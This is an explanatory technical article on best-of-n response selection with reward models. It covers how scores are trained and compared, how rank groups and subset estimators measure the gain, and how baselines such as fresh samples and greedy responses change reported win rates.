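# Choosing the best of several chatbot responses with a reward model, and how much the choice gains over a single response

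## How a reward model picks one response out of several

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get a better response from a chatbot without retraining it. The chatbot writes n responses to the same prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the user receives the response with the highest score. The reward model is a language model adapted to output a single number, meant to predict which response people would prefer. The gain over a single response depends on how much the n responses differ in quality and how well the score tracks that quality.

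### Why one prompt yields different responses

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. For example, if the most likely token had a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the chance of drawing it every time would be about 1 in 38,000. Because each token depends on the ones before it, one unusual draw near the start can completely change the rest of the reply.

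A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The model outputs a raw value z for each token, and the software turns these values into probabilities by computing e^(z/T) for each token, where T is the temperature, and dividing each result by the total. If three candidate tokens have raw values of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 87% at a temperature of 0.5, 67% at 1 and 51% at 2.

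At a temperature of zero, the software takes the most likely token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. The same prompt then gives the same response each time, apart from the effects of small numerical differences between runs. Greedy decoding is therefore useless for best-of-n, because the reward model would have n copies of one response to rank.

A temperature of zero, which produces the greedy response, can still be the best setting for a single response. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it in the final human evaluations because it did better than higher temperatures. For best-of-n, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used 0.8 after tuning the temperature with human evaluations. Sampling for variety may therefore make a typical response worse than the greedy one, in which case selection has to make up that difference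 before it gains anything.

### How a reward model learns from choices

A reward model is trained on comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, which people find much easier than writing an ideal response. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many chatbots. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the person preferred the second answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey, points out that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative shown, so it may not be good or even correct.

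To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with a small layer that outputs one number. Call this number r(x, y), the score of response y to prompt x. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If response A scores d points more than response B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

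P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A response that leads by 1 point has about a 73% chance of being preferred, rising to 88% for a 2-point lead and 95% for a 3-point lead. WebGPT's scores use this scale, and Nakano and colleagues state the 73% figure.

Training then adjusts the reward model's weights until its predictions fit the recorded choices. For each pair the penalty, known as the logistic loss, is

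loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^(−d))], where d = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected).

When the two responses have equal scores, the loss is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). It falls to 0.31 if the chosen response is ahead by 1 point and rises to 1.31 if it is behind by 1. With a 3-point gap, the loss is 0.05 if the chosen response is ahead and 3.05 if it is behind, so confident errors dominate the training. Ties need a separate rule, and Nakano and colleagues counted each tie as half a preference for each answer.

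The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 points to every score would not change it, and a score on its own has no meaning. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting their scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0. The two responses in a training pair always answer the same prompt, so the loss does not keep the zero point the same across prompts. A response that scores 2 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. This is harmless for best-of-n, because all the candidates answer the same prompt.

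The percentages are predictions, and they can only be as good as the data. People disagree about which of two texts is better. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. The larger of the project's two reward models, with 6.7 billion parameters, was trained on summaries of Reddit posts. On summaries of news articles, it matched the human choice 66.5% of the time, about as often as the human labelers matched each other (66.9%).

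### Best-of-n, step by step

With a trained reward model in hand, the procedure is short.

1. The chatbot samples n complete responses to prompt x, independently of each other and at a temperature above zero. Together they form the pool.
2. The reward model scores each response together with the prompt. A standard reward model scores finished text only, so every response has to run to its end.
3. The software sorts the pool by score, shows the user the top response and discards the rest.

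In symbols, with y₁ to yₙ as the pool:

selected response = argmax r(x, yᵢ), over i = 1, …, n.

The argmax is the response with the highest score, however small its lead. In a toy example from Lambert, four responses to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the first is chosen. If the scores are read on a logistic scale, people would be expected to prefer it to the runner-up only 55% of the time, based on its lead of 0.2, and to the lowest scorer 62% of the time, based on its lead of 0.5.

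Developers can also use the same reward model to train the chatbot, through reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when the chatbot drifted from its starting point:

r(x, y) − β log [π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)]

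Here π is the probability of the response under the chatbot being trained, π₀ is its probability under the original chatbot, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, training can lead the chatbot to produce odd text that happens to score well.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n use their extra computation at different times. Reinforcement learning uses it in training, which took about 320 GPU-days for the model with 6.7 billion parameters (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Afterwards, each reply takes a single generation. Best-of-n needs no further training and leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged, but every reply takes n generations and n scorings. The samples do not depend on each other, so they can run in parallel, and the user's wait grows much less than the total computation does. Best-of-n is an example of what *A Survey on Self-Improving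 Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls test-time scaling, which uses more computation on a reply and typically leaves no lasting change in the model.

Best-of-n is also limited to responses the chatbot can already write, so if all n are bad, the user gets the least bad one. But it is simple, and Nakano and colleagues noted that it doesn't need the careful tuning that reinforcement learning does. They also found that adding reinforcement learning to best-of-n helped little. One reason they suggested is that reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

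Both OpenAI papers, on summarization and on WebGPT, call best-of-n "rejection sampling", but Lambert reserves that term for a training method. In this method, developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, select the top ones with a reward model and then train the chatbot on them. The selection is the same as in best-of-n, but the training changes the chatbot's weights.

### From dialogue reranking to WebGPT

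Choosing among candidate replies predates today's chatbots. In *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators*, Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019) wanted to stop dialogue systems from giving bland, safe replies such as "Maybe, I don't know." They used more than 15,000 conversations from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which Amazon's users talked to contestants' chatbots. Annotators answered four yes-or-no questions about each chatbot reply: was it comprehensible, was it on topic, was it interesting, and did they want to continue the conversation? The researchers used these labels to train four evaluators.

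The response generator then produced 15 candidates, and a small reranking model used the evaluators' outputs to choose one. The generator stayed unchanged, as in the later best-of-n method, but the candidates came from beam search, which keeps the most likely partial sentences at each step instead of sampling at random. The reranker also learned to favour whichever candidate had the higher BLEU score, a measure of word overlap with the reply in the original conversation, rather than learning from human choices between responses. Human judgment affected the choice only through the evaluators.

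Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model on people's choices between summaries, and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. They mainly used reinforcement learning, but they also used best-of-n to compare the reward model with ROUGE, an older measure of word overlap. They selected summaries by each score, varied how many summaries they chose from, and asked people to judge the results.

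Best-of-n became part of the main system in WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web through a text-based browser and wrote paragraph-length answers with references. Nakano and colleagues sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers per question and kept the one that the reward model ranked highest. Their best system used 64 answers and, for simplicity, no reinforcement learning, which brought no significant benefit when added to selection. Selection also did better than reinforcement learning when each was used alone. Browsing may be part of the reason, because 64 attempts can visit many more websites than one, and the reward model scores each answer after the search, with its references attached.

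### Selection in 2025 and 2026

Most recent examples involve hard technical questions. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes running many independent lines of reasoning on one question, then picking an answer by majority vote, by asking a second language model to check the work, or with a learned scoring model. With the scoring model and computation equal to 256 samples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and the gains continued past the point where majority voting levelled off. This method was used only in research and was not included in the version of the model available to customers.

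In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with a single attempt at each. It solved 82.0% when the researchers sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded any that broke the software's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to select from the rest. Because of the test filter, the 4.8-point gain is not due to the scoring model alone.

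Lambert writes that techniques related to best-of-n are often behind the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which spend extra computation on a user's question. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, from August 2025, describes gpt-5-thinking-pro in ChatGPT as the ordinary thinking model on a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", and OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Pro in the same terms in April 2026. That phrase can also refer to methods other than best-of-n. In *PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, the model merges the findings of parallel attempts into a new answer instead of choosing one of them. So although a Pro label is good evidence that a product runs several attempts at once, it is weak evidence that a reward model chooses between them.

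For GPQA and SWE-bench, an answer key or a hidden test settles whether the selected response was right. Most of what people ask a chatbot has no such key. When someone wants advice on a difficult letter, a good response is one that people would prefer. The reward model only predicts that preference, and its predictions have known faults. When labelers improved summaries by making them shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A selector with that bias will tend to pick responses that are longer than people want. Selecting strongly for the reward model's score can also raise the score while quality falls, a failure known as overoptimization.

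The reward model's own scores cannot show whether best-of-n gives the user a better response, because the highest score in a pool is never below the pool's average, whatever the scores measure. If a reward model assigned scores at random, those scores would still show a gain from best-of-n, and the gain would grow with n, even though the user would in effect receive a random response. The chosen response therefore has to be evaluated by a different reward model, a language model acting as judge, or the people whose preferences the score is supposed to predict.

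## How sampled responses are sorted into rank groups

A response that a reward model selects can be good or bad by luck, so researchers test selection on many prompts. They sample a pool of responses for each prompt, rank each pool separately, and then study the responses with the same rank as a group.

Suppose there are M prompts and the chatbot writes N responses to each. The reward model ranks the N responses to each prompt from the highest score to the lowest. Rank group k consists of the k-th ranked response to each prompt, so it contains M responses. With 500 prompts and four responses to each, there are four rank groups of 500 responses. Rank group 1 contains the responses that users would have seen under best-of-4.

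The literature has no single fixed term for these groups. Papers often name only the ends of the ranking, as the best-of-N and the worst-of-N. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, give a formula that covers every rank. They treat the response at a given rank as an order statistic, the statistical name for the value at a given place in a sorted sample. Let F be the share of the chatbot's possible responses to a prompt that score lower than one particular response. For that response to finish k-th in a pool of N, k − 1 of the others must score higher and the remaining N − k must score lower. Its chance of finishing k-th is therefore

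P(rank k) = C(N − 1, k − 1) × F^(N − k) × (1 − F)^(k − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, a response that beats 90% of what the chatbot would write has a 72.9% chance of coming first in a pool of four, a 24.3% chance of coming second, and a 2.8% chance of finishing lower. A rank thus depends partly on which other responses happened to be in the pool, and the second group contains many responses that would have come first in a different draw.

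### Why the ranking stays within each prompt

Take two prompts with four scored responses each.

| Rank within the prompt | Prompt A | Prompt B | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | −1 | 3 |

If all eight scores went into one list, the top half would be 9, 8, 8 and 7, all from prompt A. Comparing the top half with the bottom half would then compare the two prompts, not show whether the reward model distinguishes good responses to prompt A from bad ones. Prompt A may be an easier question, or its scores may happen to run high. The zero point can differ between prompts, so the scores for prompt B could all be 20 points higher without changing the predicted preferences among its responses, and prompt B would then fill the top half.

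Ranking within prompts avoids this problem because every group contains one response to each prompt. Adding 20 points to the score of every response to prompt B raises all four group means by 10, so the differences between them stay the same.

The four group means average 4.25, which is also the average of all eight scores and so the mean score of a single random response. These averages match because the groups together contain every sampled response exactly once. Ranking puts the higher-scoring responses in the top group, whose mean is 1.25 points above that of a random response in this example, and the lower-scoring ones in the groups below. It does not change the average of the whole pool.

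### Using one pool to estimate every smaller n

A pool of four responses is also enough to estimate how well best-of-2 and best-of-3 would have done. In an appendix to the WebGPT paper, Nakano and colleagues derived a way to make such estimates with fewer responses than the obvious method, which is to sample n fresh responses, select one, and repeat this many times for each value of n. They considered the obvious method wasteful because each estimate uses n responses that are not reused for other values of n.

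The method averages the best-of-n result over all C(N, n) ways of drawing n responses from the pool of N. The chatbot wrote the N responses independently, so any n of them are a valid best-of-n sample, and the average is an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average.

Sorting makes it unnecessary to go through the subsets one by one. Number the responses upwards, so that response 1 has the lowest score and response N the highest. Response i is the top scorer in a subset only if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. There are C(i − 1, n − 1) subsets of that kind, which gives

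weight of response i = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n).

With N = 4 and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The lowest-scoring response is the top scorer in none of them, the second-lowest in one, the second-highest in two and the highest in three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The weighted average is (8 × 1 + 8 × 2 + 9 × 3) / 6 = 8.5 for prompt A and (0 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 6 = 1.33 for prompt B, and the mean of the two is 4.92. Applying the weights to the four group means gives the same answer.

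| n | Weights, from the lowest rank to the highest | Estimated mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 4.92 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 5.50 |

The computation avoided by sorting grows quickly with the size of the pool. A pool of 64 responses contains about 490 trillion subsets of 16, and sorting the pool once removes the need to examine each one.

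One score can be used to sort the pool and another to compute the average. Nakano and colleagues sorted answers with the reward model that made the selection, then averaged scores from a second reward model they had trained on a separate part of the data. Ratings from people or a language model can replace the second model's scores, so one set of rated pools is enough to estimate the gain for every n up to N according to any judge.

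The estimates are unbiased at every n, but they tend to be noisiest at the largest n, because at n = N each prompt contributes only one response. Researchers can reduce the noise by using more prompts or by sampling pools larger than the largest n they care about.

### Scores, pairwise comparisons and lists

A standard reward model scores each response on its own (pointwise ranking). Other ranking models compare two responses and pick the better one (pairwise ranking) or order a whole pool at once (listwise ranking). The methods differ in how much compute they need and in how they fail.

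| Method | Judgments for N responses | N = 8 | N = 64 | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scores | N | 8 | 64 | Full ranking | Scores that cluster or tie |
| Sequential search | N − 1 | 7 | 63 | Winner only | Winner can depend on the order of comparisons |
| Knockout | N − 1 | 7 | 63 | Winner and a rough order | One wrong result eliminates a response |
| Full tournament | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 2,016 | Full ranking | Cost |
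| Listwise | 1 | 1 | 1 | Full ranking | Long prompts and effects of position |

Scoring each response independently can run in parallel and always produces a consistent order, but it can fail to separate responses of similar quality. *RankBuffer* (2026) describes this problem in language models that grade responses against written criteria, where the grades within a pool often tie or fall in a narrow range. In its experiments, training a chatbot on the ranks of eight responses gave an average benchmark result 3.83 points above that of the best method based on independent grades. But the same language model ranked the responses in training and judged the final benchmarks, so part of that advantage may reflect the model's preferences.

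A pairwise model can compare two responses directly, without having to fit its preferences onto a single scale. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, trained both kinds of model on the same human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The pairwise model matched 72.5% of new human choices and the scoring model 70.9%. Pairwise models do not always do better, however. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, compared the two designs on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. With a base model of 9 billion parameters, ordinary pairwise training scored 81.2% and the scoring model 79.1%, but with one of 2 billion, pairwise training scored only 53.8% and the scoring model 65.5%.

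Sequential search is the simplest way to find a winner by pairwise comparison. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the software starts with the first response as the current best, compares the current best with each of the other responses in turn, and replaces it whenever it loses. Removing the winner and repeating the search on the remaining responses produces a full ranking. For eight responses, that takes 7 + 6 + … + 1 = 28 comparisons, as many as comparing every pair once.

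A knockout needs as many comparisons as one sequential search, but many of them can run at the same time. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) pairs the responses at random and sends each winner to the next round until one is left, which takes three rounds for a pool of eight. In *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), a knockout chose among eight answers to each competition mathematics problem in the MATH dataset, and accuracy rose from round to round.

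A knockout tournament is less useful for building rank groups, because it shows only the winner's place clearly. Even if every comparison is correct, the second-best of eight responses has a three in seven chance of being randomly drawn in the same half as the best, and so losing to it before the final.

In a full tournament, the ranking model compares every pair of responses, and each response gets a point for every win. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that this method picks an acceptable response under certain conditions. Suppose a pool has two acceptable and three unacceptable responses, and the ranking model is right whenever it compares one of each. Each acceptable response beats all three unacceptable ones, so it gets at least three points. An unacceptable response can beat only the other two unacceptable ones, so it gets at most two.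 The top scorer must therefore be acceptable, however the remaining comparisons turn out.

A knockout would also succeed under that assumption, since only another acceptable response could eliminate an acceptable one. The extra comparisons help when the ranking model makes mistakes, because a response that wrongly loses one comparison misses a single point in a full tournament but is eliminated from a knockout.

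Pairwise results can also contradict each other. The ranking model may prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. According to *Fortytwo* (2025), such cycles are quite common with language models. A sequential search then returns whichever response enters last. For example, if A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. *Fortytwo* fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons, including the contradictory ones, to find the scores that best match the results overall.

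The number of cycles is a useful check on the ranking model. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) describes a long-established measure, the number of circular triads, which are sets of three items where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Two of the eight possible patterns of results among three items are circular, so a model that picked winners by coin flip would make a quarter of all triads circular on average. A pool of eight responses contains 56 triads, so a count near 14 would suggest the model's choices are little better than chance, while a count near zero would mean they closely fit a single ranking.

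The order in which a language model reads two responses can also change which one it chooses. *Knockout LLM Assessment* therefore also reports results corrected for this bias. Running each comparison in both orders reveals the bias but doubles the number of comparisons. Randomizing the order requires no extra comparisons, but it only turns a consistent bias into random error.

Listwise ranking needs the fewest calls, since the model reads the whole pool and returns an order. The prompt in *RankBuffer* asks for every response's number exactly once, from worst to best. But the model has to compare many long texts at once, and a response's position in the list may affect its rank. *RankBuffer* shortens the lists by first placing each new response among a few older responses whose order is already known. The model then ranks together only the new responses that fall in the same gap.

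### Ties and near-duplicates

Reward models sometimes give different responses exactly the same score, although in theory this should almost never happen. Haldar and colleagues collected five responses to each of 3,854 prompts, scored them with a public reward model, and found at least one exact tie for 444 of the prompts (11.52%).

Some responses tied because the reward model ran in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only about eight significant binary digits. Near the median score of 14.56, the closest values it can represent are 0.0625 apart, and above 32 they are 0.25 apart. Smaller differences disappear in rounding. This does little harm to best-of-n, because a lead of 0.0625 would correspond to a predicted preference of only 51.6% for the higher-scoring response. Sorting responses into rank groups still requires a rule for ordering ties, such as the two responses that score 8 on prompt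 A.

Ordering tied responses at random is the safest choice. Software that searches for the highest score commonly returns the first one it finds, which is harmless if the responses are in random order but favours a model whose responses always come first in the list. Another solution is to average the judge's ratings of the tied responses and enter that average at each of the ranks they share.

Haldar and colleagues instead removed every pool with a tie or a gap of less than 0.5 points between neighbouring ranks. That left 2,279 of the 3,854 prompts, or 59%. The filter suits their purpose of training models on clear rankings. It would make a test of best-of-n misleading, because users also need answers to the other 41% of prompts, on which the reward model barely distinguishes some of the responses.

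Near-duplicates are responses that say almost the same thing, whatever their scores. They reduce the choice, so a pool of eight responses with only three distinct answers offers little more than a pool of three. In *HAF-RM*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) sampled eight responses per prompt from a Mistral model but only four from the smaller Phi-2, because Phi-2's responses tended to be more alike. Exact copies should still stay in the pool when estimating the gain, because removing them would make the chatbot look more varied than users would find it.

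Similar responses also make it hard to tell which reward model chooses better. Srivastava and colleagues had two reward models choose from the same pools of responses to 2,985 prompts, then asked GPT-4 which choice was better. GPT-4 called 58% of the comparisons ties when the pools held 4 responses and 33% when they held 32. Presumably the two reward models had often picked the same response, which is more likely in a small pool.

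### Pools from one model and pools that mix models

The five responses to each prompt in Haldar and colleagues' dataset came from four different models, one of which contributed two responses at different settings. The researchers mixed the models deliberately, to produce clear differences in quality. Before they applied the filter, the ranks looked like this:

| Source of the response | Mean score | Ranked first | Ranked last |
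|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, temperature 0.25 | 18.67 | 31.76% | 2.83% |
| Qwen 7B, temperature 0.7 | 17.58 | 22.08% | 3.30% |
| Llama 8B, temperature 0.7 | 17.32 | 28.23% | 8.85% |
| Qwen 7B, temperature 1.0 | 16.74 | 16.19% | 5.27% |
| Qwen 1.5B, temperature 0.8 | 4.02 | 1.74% | 79.76% |

If the source of a response didn't affect its rank, each source would come first in 20% of the pools and last in 20%. Instead, the smallest model wrote almost 80% of the responses in the bottom group. Comparing the top group with the bottom group would therefore mostly show that larger models write better than a very small one.

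The same problem affects the comparison with an average response. The five sources have a mean score of 14.87, and always showing Qwen 14B's response would raise it to 18.67 without any selection between individual responses. The gain measured in a mixed pool therefore combines the benefit of choosing a better source with the benefit of choosing a better response.

A measurement of what best-of-n adds to a particular chatbot should use only responses from that chatbot, all sampled at the same settings. Temperature can matter too. The 7B model's lower-temperature response came first more often than its higher-temperature one, although another sampling setting also differed between the two. The subset estimator also needs responses from one model at the same settings, because a random half of a mixed pool does not represent repeated sampling from any one model.

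### What the lower groups reveal

The reward model's scores fall from each rank to the next because the responses are ranked by those scores. If the scores track quality, another judge's ratings should also fall steadily from the top-ranked group to the lowest.

The top two groups deserve the closest attention. The weights in the subset estimator imply that

gain from the last sample = (mean of top group − mean of second group) / N,

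where the gain from the last sample is the estimate for best-of-N minus the estimate for best-of-(N − 1). In the two-prompt example this is (5.5 − 4.5) / 4 = 0.25, the step from 5.25 to 5.50. If the judge rates the top group no higher than the second, the last sample has added nothing. Suppose a judge rates the groups 4.5, 5, 4 and 3 from top to bottom. The estimates for n = 1 to 4 are then 4.13, 4.58, 4.63 and 4.50, so best-of-4 does worse than best-of-3 even though its reward-model scores are higher.

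The ratings across the rank groups show where a gain comes from. Ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 1, from the highest-ranked group to the lowest, would mean that the reward model separates bad responses from good ones but cannot rank the good ones. Best-of-2 would reach 5, and more samples would not help. Ratings of 7, 4, 3 and 2 have the same average of 4, but best-of-2 would reach 5.33 and best-of-4 would reach 7. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% between two groups has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a narrow lead for the second group could be chance.

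Top-k recall, another way to check a ranking, measures how often the reward model finds the responses that a judge places in the top k. In the HAF-RM experiments, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo rank the pools. With eight Mistral responses per prompt, reward models trained in the ordinary way found the response GPT-4-turbo ranked first 16.0% of the time, against 12.5% for random choice. Their top-2 recall was 30.6%, against 25% for random choice. The researchers' training method raised the two figures to 18.2% and 34.9%.

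These results are weak, but they do not prove that selection gained little. Recall counts choosing a nearly equal response as a complete miss, and GPT-4-turbo's ranking may be unreliable when responses are close in quality. Ratings for each rank group would show how much quality was lost through these misses.

Pace and colleagues' method, West-of-N, samples up to 64 responses to a prompt, picks the best and the worst with a pairwise model, and uses the two as a new training example for a reward model. Comparing every pair among 64 responses would take 2,016 comparisons, so they ran a smaller tournament instead. As N grew, GPT-4 agreed more often that the supposed best response was better than the supposed worst. With N = 2, where the method labels two random responses, the new examples made the reward model worse because too many labels were wrong. With N = 64, they raised its accuracy on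 Reddit summaries from 70.9% to 72.5%, while doubling the amount of human data raised it to 71.6%.

A theorem in the paper helps explain why the extremes are easier to label. If the pairwise model's predicted probabilities are never off by more than ε, the label on the best-worst pair is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. With errors of up to 0.1, at least 80% of these labels would still be correct. Because the argument relies on the most clear-cut pair available, the bound only makes sense if people would agree almost unanimously about at least one pair.

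Agreement about the best and worst responses is weak evidence for best-of-n. A reward model that could only identify terrible responses would easily pass this test, and so would one whose top group was slightly worse than its second. Pace and colleagues also found that the best and worst responses became less typical of the chatbot's writing as N grew, and they warned that a reward model could score such unusual responses incorrectly. They saw no sign of this in pools of up to 64 responses, but their comparison of best with worst could not have detected a small reversal between the first and second ranks.

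## What the top-ranked group is compared with, and how the gain is measured

The gain is the distance between the top-ranked group and a one-response baseline. Researchers can choose among several baselines and several ways to measure the distance, so the same responses can produce very different numbers. Papers use "a single response" to mean at least four things:

- a fresh random sample, which the chatbot writes independently of the pool
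- a random member of the pool, which may turn out to be the selected response itself
- the pool average, which is the judge's mean score over all the responses in the pool
- a greedy response, which the chatbot writes at a temperature of zero.

Using a fresh sample, a random pool member or the pool average as the baseline makes little difference to a comparison of mean scores. The chatbot generated all the responses in the same way, so their expected scores are equal. The pool average is the least noisy baseline and needs no extra generation. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, used the pool average to compare ways of choosing training data for a reward model. They sampled eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts and took the average judge score of the eight as the score of a random choice.

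### A pool member is easier to beat than a fresh sample

With win rates, the choice between a fresh sample and a pool member matters. Suppose the selecting reward model is also the judge, and no two responses have the same score. The fresh sample is one more draw on top of the pool's n. Each of these n + 1 independent responses is equally likely to have the highest score. The selected response loses only if the fresh sample has the highest score of all, which has a probability of 1/(n + 1). Therefore

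P(best-of-n beats a fresh sample) = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

Now suppose the baseline is a random member of the pool. With probability 1/n it is the selected response itself, which counts as a tie and so as half a win. Otherwise the selected response wins, because it has the highest score in the pool. This gives

win rate against a random pool member = (n − 1)/n + 1/2 × 1/n = 1 − 1/(2n).

| n | Against a fresh sample | Against a random pool member |
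|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 75% |
| 4 | 80% | 87.5% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 93.8% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 99.2% |

The selected response always beats the pool average when n is at least 2. The same best-of-4 responses can therefore have a win rate of 80% against a fresh sample, 87.5% against a pool member, or 100% against the pool average. Comparing with a pool member gives best-of-n the win rate that best-of-(2n − 1) would have against a fresh sample, so best-of-4 looks as good as best-of-7.

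It is fairer to compare the selected response with a fresh sample, which is what the user would have received without selection. With an existing pool of five responses, researchers can set one aside as the baseline, select from the other four, and repeat until each response has been the baseline once. The selected response wins four of the five comparisons and loses only when the top-ranked response is the baseline, which gives the correct win rate of 80%.

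Ties lower the win rate. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that best-of-n's win rate against a single response is at most n/(n + 1) for every prompt, which is 80% for best-of-4. If the score only records whether an answer is right, and half of the chatbot's answers are right, best-of-4 returns a right answer 15 times in 16. But many comparisons are then between two right answers, and if a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 71.9%.

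The formulas apply when the selector also judges the comparison. If another judge scores the responses, best-of-4 can win at most 80% of the time against a fresh sample, and a selector that picked at random would win 50% of the time against either opponent.

### Greedy decoding can be a harder or an easier baseline

No formula gives the win rate against a greedy response, because a greedy response is not a random draw. The main comparison of greedy and sampled responses is *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (July 2024), in which Song, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and six smaller open models. They ran each model once with greedy decoding and 16 to 128 times at a temperature of 1.0, then compared the greedy score with the average of the sampled runs.

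Greedy decoding usually did better than sampling, leading in 31 of 35 comparisons on five benchmarks that covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and difficult user requests. The exception was AlpacaEval 2, a separate set of 805 mostly simple, open-ended instructions, where sampling had the higher average for six of the seven models. The researchers suggested that this might be because its tasks are easier and more open-ended.

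The AlpacaEval exception is fairly weak evidence for sampling. Only Llama-3-8B-Instruct clearly improved, from 26.8 with greedy decoding to 29.2 with sampling. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 2.4 points lower with sampling, and the other four models gained at most 1.0 point, which is no more than about the standard deviation between runs.

In the same study, two reward models chose among responses sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The pools held up to 16 responses on AlpacaEval, up to 32 on MMLU-Redux (general knowledge), and up to 128 on GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The table shows results for the better reward model on each benchmark. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for response length. The others are percentages of correct answers.

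| Benchmark | Sampling average | Greedy | Selected | Oracle choice | Gain over sampling | Gain over greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 31.2 | 41.2 | +2.0 | +4.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 50.7 | 47.8 | 63.9 | 90.3 | +13.2 | +16.1 |
| GSM8K | 64.4 | 67.6 | 85.7 | 98.3 | +21.3 | +18.1 |
| HumanEval | 31.8 | 58.5 | 62.2 | 92.1 | +30.4 | +3.7 |

On HumanEval, the gain over an average sample was 30.4 points, eight times the gain over the greedy response. Most of those points made up for the way sampling had lowered scores, because the researchers allowed even the least likely tokens and a single bad token can break a program. On AlpacaEval, the greedy response scored lower than an average sample, so measuring against it more than doubled the gain.

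Newer results also depend on the model and the task. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested Microsoft's Phi-4 on a narrow task, writing out tree-structured expressions in a form from which they should be recoverable. Accuracy was 35.7% with greedy decoding, 30.7% at a temperature of 0.4 and 13.9% at 1.0. Temperature hardly affected accuracy on the simplest expressions. *3DCodeBench* (2026), in which models write code that builds 3D objects, found no clear difference between temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0 for Gemini 3 Flash and Pro. The smaller Flash Lite did best at 0.7. With greedy decoding, it also used a lot of reasoning, about 63,000 tokens per task.

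Some researchers put the greedy response in the pool. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, built the JETTS benchmark from pools of one greedy response and nine samples. They set the greedy response's performance to 0 and the oracle choice's to 1. On average over the datasets and chatbots, random choice scored −0.193 and the best reward model 0.113. Prometheus-2 7B, a language model trained to judge responses, scored −0.107, so selecting with it was better than choosing at random but worse than returning the greedy response.

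The right baseline is the response the chatbot would give its users without selection, at the settings that suit a single response. If it is unclear which response that would be, researchers should report comparisons with both a fresh sample and a greedy response. Neither baseline accounts for the extra computation that the other responses in the pool require.

### Four measures of the gain

Papers usually report one of four measures.

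| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Mean score gain | The judge's mean score for the selected responses, minus its mean score for the baseline |
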